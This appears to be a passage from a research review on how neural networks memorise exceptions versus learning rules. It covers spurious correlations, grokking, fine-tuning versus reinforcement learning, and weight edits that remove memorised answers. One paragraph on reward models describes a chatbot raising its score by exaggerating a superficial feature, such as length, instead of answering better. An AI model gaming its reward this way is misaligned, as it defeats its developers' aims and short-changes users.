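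Bayat and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss and needs a group label for every training example. Results also depend on whether the images in the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, have group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

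| Method | Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation only | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) |
| Memorisation-aware training | Validation only | 88.1 (90.4) | 90.5 (92.4) |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 86.5 (90.2) | 88.3 (93.1) |
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4 (83.5) | 54.3 (95.4) |
| Memorisation-aware training | None | 88.1 (90.4) | 89.9 (92.3) |

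Ordinary training did better on CelebA without group labels than with them, so its scores probably vary considerably between runs. The gains from memorisation-aware training are much larger than that difference. On Waterbirds, however, two rival methods reached slightly over 90% when they had group labels for validation.

The method requires training two extra networks and tuning one extra setting. When group labels were used for validation, it also lowered average accuracy by 6.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA. Some loss is expected, because *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve accuracy on data from the same source as the training data.

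Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds. After ordinary training, the exceptions had higher scores than typical images, whereas after memorisation-aware training the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. This result fits their account but doesn't show that memorising caused the errors, because anything that helps a network recognise new exceptions will also lower the exceptions' scores if training accuracy stays the same.

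### Switching off the memorised exceptions

A more direct test is to remove what a network has memorised and see whether it does better on new exceptions. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tried this on a network trained on CelebA. For each of 100 photographs from the smallest group, they looked for the fewest neurons they could remove to change the network's answer on that photograph while preserving its answers on others. Changing the answer took fewer removals for these photographs than for those from other groups, which is a sign of memorisation. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons improved worst-group accuracy on test images.

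The FairDropout method trains a network so that its memorising neurons can be removed afterwards. It divides the neurons in one layer into a shared set, which is active for every training example, and a memorising set, from which each example uses its own fixed random selection. Switching off the whole memorising set after training raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 45% to about 80%.

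Both figures come from the same trained network, so they are stronger evidence that memorised exceptions do harm than a comparison between training methods would be. But the result depends on the settings. In another series of tests on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.7% to 56.1% when the shared set grew from 20% to 50% of the layer. The method also assumes that the shared neurons memorise little, which Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge but did not test. Gains on other datasets were smaller, such as from 68.6% to 70.6% on chest X-rays.

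You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also found that a few neurons matter most for exceptions. Switching off up to three neurons in a Waterbirds network changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the small groups, but by no more than 2.2 points on the large ones. Yet memorising the training exceptions does not account for most of this network's errors on new ones. Its accuracy was 47.8% in training and 35.7% in testing on landbirds over water, and 69.6% and 57.0% on waterbirds over land, a drop of only 12 to 13 points in each group. The network still misclassified more than half of its training images of landbirds over water, so plenty of error remained to push it towards using the bird, but it relied on the background anyway.

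### Networks that recognise the bird but follow the background

The strongest evidence against the account contradicts its claim that the network fails to learn the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The Waterbirds networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as that network, but they gave the original background too much weight when it was present.

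Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds without any exceptions, so it had none to memorise. Its worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 38.4%, but rose to 94% when the birds were shown on a grey background. A spurious feature can thus mislead a network that has memorised no exceptions. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds. To rule this out, the researchers trained other networks from scratch on images with an easy handwritten digit above a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the networks still learned the harder picture well. When it always matched, they learned cars and trucks much less well.

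Because a network has often already learned the useful features, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only its last layer, which weighs the features, on a small set of images with balanced groups. Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for this method on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that GroupDRO's advantage over ordinary training also comes largely from better weights in the last layer rather than better core features.

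A narrower version of the account could still be true despite these findings. The theorem of Bayat and colleagues concerns only the weights on ready-made features, so memorised exceptions could still stop a network from giving enough weight to an animal it can already recognise. Fazla and Hashemi measured how a Waterbirds network's output responded to each part of an image during training, and found that the network came to rely on the background much sooner than on the bird. This supports the first step of the account, but not the claim that memorisation then stops the learning.

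Core features are not always available to a new last layer. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that networks learn them well in ordinary training only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines last-layer retraining on medical data and finds that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to spurious features.

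### Exceptions in language data

Exceptions can also teach a network the rule. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied models such as BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models pre-trained on large amounts of text did better on examples that broke a spurious pattern, because they generalised from the few such examples in their training data. When those examples were too scarce, the pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

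Memorisation-aware training also helped BERT, though less than it helped image networks. In one collection of sentence pairs, negation words such as "not" tend to appear with the label "contradiction". With group labels for validation, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 74.6% on these pairs and from 69.5% to 74.0% on a collection of toxic and harmless comments. Without group labels, the gain on the comments was less than one percentage point.

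Reward models are a more recent case. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score the answers of a chatbot in training. If people usually preferred the longer answer, a reward model could learn to favour length and memorise the pairs in which the shorter answer won. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models memorised pairs that went against a preference for a superficial feature, but still applied that preference when they scored new answers. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can raise its score by exaggerating the superficial feature instead of giving better answers.

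## How longer training can replace memorised answers with a rule

Bayat and colleagues argue that learning stalls once a network has memorised its exceptions, because hardly any error is left to correct. But training can still change a network that already fits all its training data. The clearest case is grokking, in which accuracy on new examples can jump from near chance to near 100% long after memorisation. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small arithmetic tasks (*Grokking*, 2022).

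### Sums that wrap around

The tasks use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and any sum of 97 or more is reduced by 97, so 70 + 50 gives 120 − 97 = 23. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a network on some of these sums and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 70 comes after 69.

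Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 400,000 parameters. In their most striking run, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training pairs right within 1,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the parameters. On unseen pairs it barely improved before step 100,000, so stopping the run at step 10,000 would have shown only severe overfitting. It took nearly a million steps to get almost all the unseen pairs right.

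The delay was shorter with larger training sets, as accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose more nearly together. On a related task, when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalise, removing 1% of the data lengthened the time to generalise by 40–50%. On a few tasks, the network never generalised. For the formula x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

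### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and worked out from its parameters how it adds. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as rotations. A full turn leads back to the start, so wrapping around needs no extra step. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, 70 is a rotation of 70/97 of a full turn, or 259.8°, and 50 is 185.6°. Together they make 445.4°, which is one full turn plus 85.4°, the position of 23.

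The network does this with sines and cosines. For a sum a + b modulo p, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each value of k is called a frequency and stands for a circle on which consecutive numbers lie k places apart. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single circle with k = 1 would barely separate the right answer from the numbers next to it, which would score 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

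When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. This is unusually direct evidence that a network follows a particular rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how the same circular representation develops in a simpler, two-layer network.

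Knowing the rule also let Nanda and colleagues track its development. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, it gradually formed much of a working rule, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed high. Over this period, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so it was coming to rely on the rule even for answers it had already memorised. Its performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when it shed its memorised answers.

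### Why weight decay favours the rule

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, pushes a network to drop memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorises and one that applies the rule. Once the network gets every training pair right, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident, which takes larger parameters. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, training increasingly favours the mechanism that produces more confidence from smaller ones.

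Whether memorising or the rule needs smaller parameters depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose, in made-up units, that memorising needs a parameter size of 1 per training pair and the rule needs 1,500 however many pairs there are. With 1,000 pairs memorising needs less, and with 4,000 the rule does. The network still memorises the 4,000 pairs first, because the rule takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about parameter size. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

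The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule if it was trained further on too little data, which nobody had reported before. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. The critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory requires. The smaller dataset contained no errors or new examples. The networks lost the rule because memorising a few answers took smaller weights than keeping it. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 new runs ended with partial accuracy on unseen pairs, including one that levelled off at 83%.

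Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also tends to keep parameters small, but less strongly. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also trace grokking to the overall size of the parameters. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

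In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on the physics of glass. They propose that the network reduces its training loss so fast that its parameters almost stop moving before it has learned the rule. When they detected this state and randomly swapped about 1% of the parameters within each layer, the network generalised much sooner. Adding large random noise had a similar effect. This doesn't contradict the earlier explanation, which concerns where training ends up rather than how quickly it gets there.

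A preference for small parameters doesn't always lead to the right rule. Sagawa and colleagues used it to explain why large networks classify birds by their backgrounds. In modular addition, the only rule that fits the data with smaller parameters than memorising needs happens to be the correct one.

### How long the change takes

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how training settings affect the time a network takes to generalise. The experiment covered 384 configurations of small networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 150,000 steps. For those runs, the time T roughly followed

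T ∝ D^(−2.04) × H^(−0.27) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where D is the share of the table used for training, H is the width of the network, η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula has an R² of 0.73, meaning that it accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T.

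Nearly all networks generalised when λ was 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% when it was 0.1. Kataria infers that below a threshold near 1, a network won't generalise however long it trains. The data don't support so strong a claim, because many networks below the threshold did generalise and the others were trained for only 150,000 steps. Power and colleagues' run without weight decay needed far more steps than that to generalise.

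The effect of width is also uncertain, because Kataria tested only three widths. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye varied the width of small transformers from 10 to 1,000, and their fitted curve implies that doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the time to generalise.

Song and Ye found that a network begins to grok only at a size larger than it needs to store the whole training set. Their training set, half of the table for division modulo 97, contains 4,656 pairs. Each answer takes about 6.6 bits, so storing them all takes about 31,000 bits. Using the method of Morris and colleagues, they measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their networks, well below the 3.6 of the earlier models. About 39,000 parameters should therefore be enough to memorise the answers, but networks with clearly more capacity than this still learned the rule without delay.

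Speed was the better predictor. Song and Ye measured the time each network took to memorise an equal amount of random data and to generalise on the real task. Memorising is slow when it uses much of a network's capacity. One of their fitted curves gives about 3,100 epochs when the data would fill half the capacity, but 37 when the data would fill a tenth. A small network therefore learns the rule before it could have memorised the table, whereas a large one memorises first and groks later.

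Across ten prime moduli, the network size at which the two times cross correlated closely with the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.99). The predicted sizes were consistently too high, however, and grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168, because the larger table would take too long to memorise. Song and Ye found some consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

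A network therefore does not have to memorise before it learns a rule, and in other experiments networks learn the rule first and memorise afterwards.

### Grokking in language models

Networks that grok are usually trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A large language model is trained on most of its text about once, and that text is far too large to memorise in full. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at around 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. The capacity figure depends on what researchers count. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when models were trained on each fact 1,000 times. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than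 English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, so limited capacity still leaves room for many memorised answers.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real-text datasets of different sizes. Predictions on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, perhaps because a model that can no longer store each text separately has to save space by using what the texts have in common. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but they compared models trained on different amounts of text, so the result is closer to double descent and does not show one model replacing its memorised answers as training goes on.

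Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for that kind of change in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using ten snapshots saved during its training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, then matched groups of these texts with groups of similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had learned later. The model therefore improved on different groups of questions at different times, not all at once. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of its parts, called experts, and after the loss had levelled off, the selections for different texts became increasingly similar. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was finding structure the texts share.

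This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments provide. A low loss doesn't prove memorisation, and Li and colleagues note that the loss on a text may level off before the model has read it. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so a jump in each group's accuracy is partly due to the grouping.

Long training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a rule, even in arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a single experiment in which a transformer, after 1.5 million steps, got about 98% of familiar kinds of addition and subtraction right but got every problem with a held-out pair of numbers wrong.

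Varma and colleagues expect efficient and inefficient mechanisms to compete in language models too, but without such sharp jumps. A language model needs many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which differ in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. Longer training also can't replace an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a capital, with anything more efficient. Grokking is further limited as evidence about misapplied knowledge because the unseen sums come from the same table as the training sums. A network that has grokked has closed its generalisation gap, but it hasn't been tested on questions where the usual method no longer applies.

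### Copying answers or rewarding them

After training a language model on its main body of text, developers usually train it further, and the method they choose may affect whether it learns a rule. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

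Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. One task was a card game in which the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The test instructions changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the answer under the training rule is 10 + 6 + 5 + 3. Under the new rule it might be (13 − 5) × (6 − 3). The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In two further tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed.

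The table gives accuracy in per cent under the changed conditions. For navigation with new direction words, it is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | Direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
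| Navigation from images | Direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images | Black suits to red | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images | New York to other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In every test, reinforcement learning helped and supervised fine-tuning did harm, though the gains from reinforcement learning were small on the card game with new values. Every attempt at reinforcement learning failed unless supervised fine-tuning had first taught the model to answer in a usable form. However, reinforcement learning could not undo the damage from too much supervised fine-tuning.

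These results show misapplied knowledge, but they don't show that memorised examples caused it. A model that always counts a king as 10 has learned a general rule from thousands of examples. Like the purple tissue slides, these examples could all have memorisation scores close to zero. The instructions stated the same card values throughout training, so the model could answer correctly without using the stated values.

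*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. When the instructions varied during training, models trained by supervised fine-tuning followed new instructions well. Example answers with worked steps helped them with harder problems, such as larger puzzles and card games with five cards. With both changes, the models matched or surpassed those trained by reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked solutions, and that some other comparisons used little training. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the example answers to narrow the gap between the two methods.

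The methods also differ in how much data they use. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem, raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did worse. It nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when the training data also included 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of these contain correct steps.

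Hou and colleagues also sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more of the new tasks with them. This resembles Feldman's long tail, except that the models carry over a way of solving problems rather than a single answer.

Supervised fine-tuning even surpassed reinforcement learning when it used a mixture of solutions from two models. However, 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result shows how much the choice of examples matters, but not that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

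Some differences in score may have little to do with reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning on one set of solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, compared with 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Random guessing would have produced a far higher score, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Such comparisons can also be distorted by contamination, where test questions appear in the training data.

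## How memorised answers are stored and recalled inside a network

In the grokking experiments on arithmetic, every training answer was correct, so a network that had learned the rule no longer needed its memorised answers. If a training answer is wrong, the network has to keep it memorised to fit the data, even after it learns the rule, without getting similar problems wrong. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how small transformers store and recall memorised answers in *Reason to Rote* by making 5% of the training answers wrong. In one of their examples, the training data give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

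### Adding first, then overriding the result

The training data contained 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 2,000 of them with wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. By the end of training, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and got nearly all of 10,000 new sums right.

Du and colleagues considered two explanations for how the network gives the memorised answer 7143 to 3012 + 2473. It might treat the problem as a special case and look up 7143 without adding anything. Or it might add the numbers as usual and then replace the result, 5485, with 7143.

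The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 it gave the true sum for almost all the mislabelled pairs, even though it had never seen those sums and training was pushing it towards the wrong answers. It began to give the wrong answers only after step 5,000. This doesn't show whether the network kept adding these pairs once it had memorised them.

Du and colleagues therefore examined the trained network's four layers. For each symbol of the input, the network keeps an internal state, a list of 256 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The network normally converts this state into an answer only after the last layer, but the researchers applied the same conversion after every layer and looked at the answer's first digit. In the example, this digit is 5 for the true sum and 7 for the stored label. One layer before the end, the first digit matched the true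 sum for about half of the mislabelled pairs and the stored label for about a tenth. After the last layer, it matched the stored label for nearly all of them and the true sum for almost none. The network was still adding the mislabelled pairs, and the last layer replaced the result with the stored label.

The override is easy to undo. When the researchers supplied the first digit of the true sum, so that the network continued from "3012 + 2473 = 5", it produced the remaining digits almost perfectly.

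A second task showed that recall can even depend on the normal calculation. Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on invented facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The network then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If it has not seen the question before, it first has to identify Drew. But if the training data give a wrong name as the answer, it could store that name with the question and never identify Drew.

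The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting a piece of information in the network's internal state. In the middle of the network, a probe recovered the true answer to more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance. Other probes identified the intermediate person, and the researchers erased the information these probes relied on until the probes were right less than 10% of the time. As a comparison, they also erased a random part of the state. Erasing the information about the intermediate person made the network much worse at answering new questions and, to a lesser extent, at recalling its stored wrong answers.

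### Why the storage is not a table

In a table, each answer has its own entry, which can be found only with the complete key. Du and colleagues tested whether recall works this way by disabling attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the addition network, two important heads read the thousands digits and two others read the hundreds digits. The first digit of a sum depends mainly on the thousands digits, and on the hundreds digits only when there is a carry.

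Disabling the heads for the thousands digits badly damaged the network's answers to new sums but did less damage to its recall of stored answers. Disabling the heads for the hundreds digits damaged recall about as much but hardly affected new sums. Recall therefore draws on many clues to identify the sum, including some that addition barely needs. Losing one clue makes the network less likely to produce the stored answer but doesn't prevent it, whereas losing part of a key in a lookup table would.

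The network stored its exceptions as small changes to neurons that it also used for addition. For example, the true sum of 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the stored label is 6108. The neuron that mattered most for this label was originally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept this broad pattern after the network had memorised the wrong answers, but its activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Replacing the activity of neurons in the upper layers with values from before memorisation sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and raised accuracy on new sums to 100%.

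The layer-by-layer result also held for a network with half a billion parameters, which Du and colleagues trained from scratch on the same sums. They found similar patterns when 2% or 10% of the answers were wrong, and expected generalisation to collapse eventually if that share kept growing.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, went much further and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Their two-layer networks learned addition modulo 113, which the networks of Nanda and colleagues had solved with waves of a few frequencies. When many of the answers were wrong, the networks did badly on new sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% wrong answers, the reduced network got nearly all new sums right, so the full network had learned the rule, but the memorised answers had masked it. The discarded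 frequencies contained most of what the network needed to reproduce the wrong answers.

Removing whole neurons helped much less, because the same neurons took part in both the rule and the exceptions. The frequency method worked only because Liu and Lu already knew how a network represents the rule, and nobody has a comparable description of most of what a language model learns.

The two studies disagree about whether a network learns a rule or its exceptions first. Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones from the start of training. Liu and Lu attribute this to using all training examples in every step, which can give mislabelled examples a stronger influence. Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 examples and different tasks. A network can thus hold both a rule and its exceptions, whichever it learns first.

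### Flat directions and the weight edit

Du and colleagues knew which answers their network had memorised because they had planted them, but developers of an ordinary language model have no list of what it has memorised. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised material by measuring how sensitive a model is to changes in its parameters.

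A direction in a trained model's parameter space is a fixed combination of changes to many parameters. If shifting the parameters slightly in a direction raises the loss sharply, the curvature in that direction is high. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat. For a single memorised text, some directions have very high curvature, because reciting the text depends on precise parameter values. These directions differ from text to text, so their curvature is lower when averaged over many texts.

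For example, suppose that 1,000 texts all depend on one direction, perhaps for grammar, and that its curvature is 1 for each text, so its average curvature is also 1. Another direction matters only for reciting one of the texts, with a curvature of 50 for that text and 0 for the rest, so its average is 50/1,000 = 0.05. Directions that serve a single example therefore look flat on average, even though they are sharply curved for that example.

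Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose training data are public. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, which are grids of parameters that convert one list of numbers into another. The researchers split each matrix W into components:

W = sum over i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the numbers entering the matrix, uᵢ is a pattern in the numbers leaving it, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the matrix connects the two. The value μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in a sample of about 20 million tokens (pieces of text), and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. A component has high average curvature if its input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to its output pattern.

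The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the top ones that together account for 60% of the total, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to parts of three of the model's 32 layers, without further training.

The edit cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. It reduced other abilities to very different degrees.

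| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall, although arithmetic follows rules. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote out the same correct steps and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then gave the correct total of 260, but the edited one gave 220.

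Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. The effect of the edit can't show which is correct, because both mechanisms would depend on flat directions. Results for facts also suggest that the edit removes whatever the model rarely uses. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, who rarely come up in training text, fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

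The edit gives clearer evidence about memorisation in image networks, because the researchers could again plant wrong labels. They trained a network on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training images, then applied a similar edit. The edited network gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in the addition network, the memorised labels had kept the network from giving correct answers that it could produce.

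Curvature may not be essential to this result. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues removed the smallest components of some weight matrices, which requires no data. In the language model, this reduced recitation to 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, about the same as the curvature edit. In the image network, it recovered 58.9% of the true labels, so curvature had only a modest advantage. Some memorised text survived the curvature edit. Changing the position of the prompt raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

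In October 2026, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested the curvature account in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough for them to calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 directions with the highest curvature preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy on real photographs, but the network then classified fewer than 30% of the noise images as it had in training. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated accuracy on photographs from recall of the noise images.

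When Bernstein and colleagues instead gave wrong labels to 10% of the real photographs, the separation across the whole network was clear if they calculated curvature using only correctly labelled photographs, but broke down if they included the mislabelled ones. In practice, developers rarely know which labels are wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model in which weak but useful features have curvature as low as that of memorised noise. Removing low-curvature directions then discards both, and whether this improves predictions depends on the amount of noise. Arithmetic in a language model could be such a feature, since it is useful but makes up little of the training text.

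### A direction for reasoning and recall

Du and colleagues studied single memorised answers, and Merullo and colleagues studied parameters. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether a language model's internal state shows if a question will lead it to reason or to recall. They took questions that call for reasoning, such as the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. For each layer they calculated

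r = average of h over the reasoning questions − average of h over the recall questions

where h is the internal state at the end of a question, just before the model starts to answer. The result is a direction in the space of internal states. If states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 3) for recall questions, r would be (3, −2).

This direction largely separated the two kinds of question in all four models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. The separation was gradual. Questions from the MMLU-Pro test that another language model, GPT-4o, had rated as requiring more reasoning tended to lie further along the direction. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, lay near the middle.

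Hong and colleagues then steered the models by changing their internal states as they answered:

new h = h + α × r

A positive α moves the state towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. In the example with two numbers, α = 0.1 would move a state of (2, 2) to (2.3, 1.8). The researchers used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions, and chose its size using separate validation questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro before and after steering.

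| Model | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 |

Gains elsewhere were smaller, ranging from 0.8 to 4.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.8 to 2.2 points on a test of factual recall. The method also requires knowing in advance whether a question calls for reasoning or recall.

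One of the examples clearly shows misapplied knowledge. A sound wave with frequency f travels through air at speed v, and LLaMA3-8B was asked for the speed of a wave with frequency 4f. The speed is still v, because it does not depend on frequency. The model started from the formula that speed is frequency times wavelength and wrongly answered v/4. Its internal state lay on the reasoning side, although the question mainly required a known fact. After the researchers steered that state towards recall, the model answered correctly.

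This was one of 184 questions that the model got wrong while its state lay on the unexpected side. Steering raised accuracy on them from 0 to 21%. That figure overstates the effect, because the model had answered all of these questions wrongly, so accuracy couldn't fall, and even random changes to multiple-choice answers would make some of them right. It would be fairer to compare steering with a random push of the same size.

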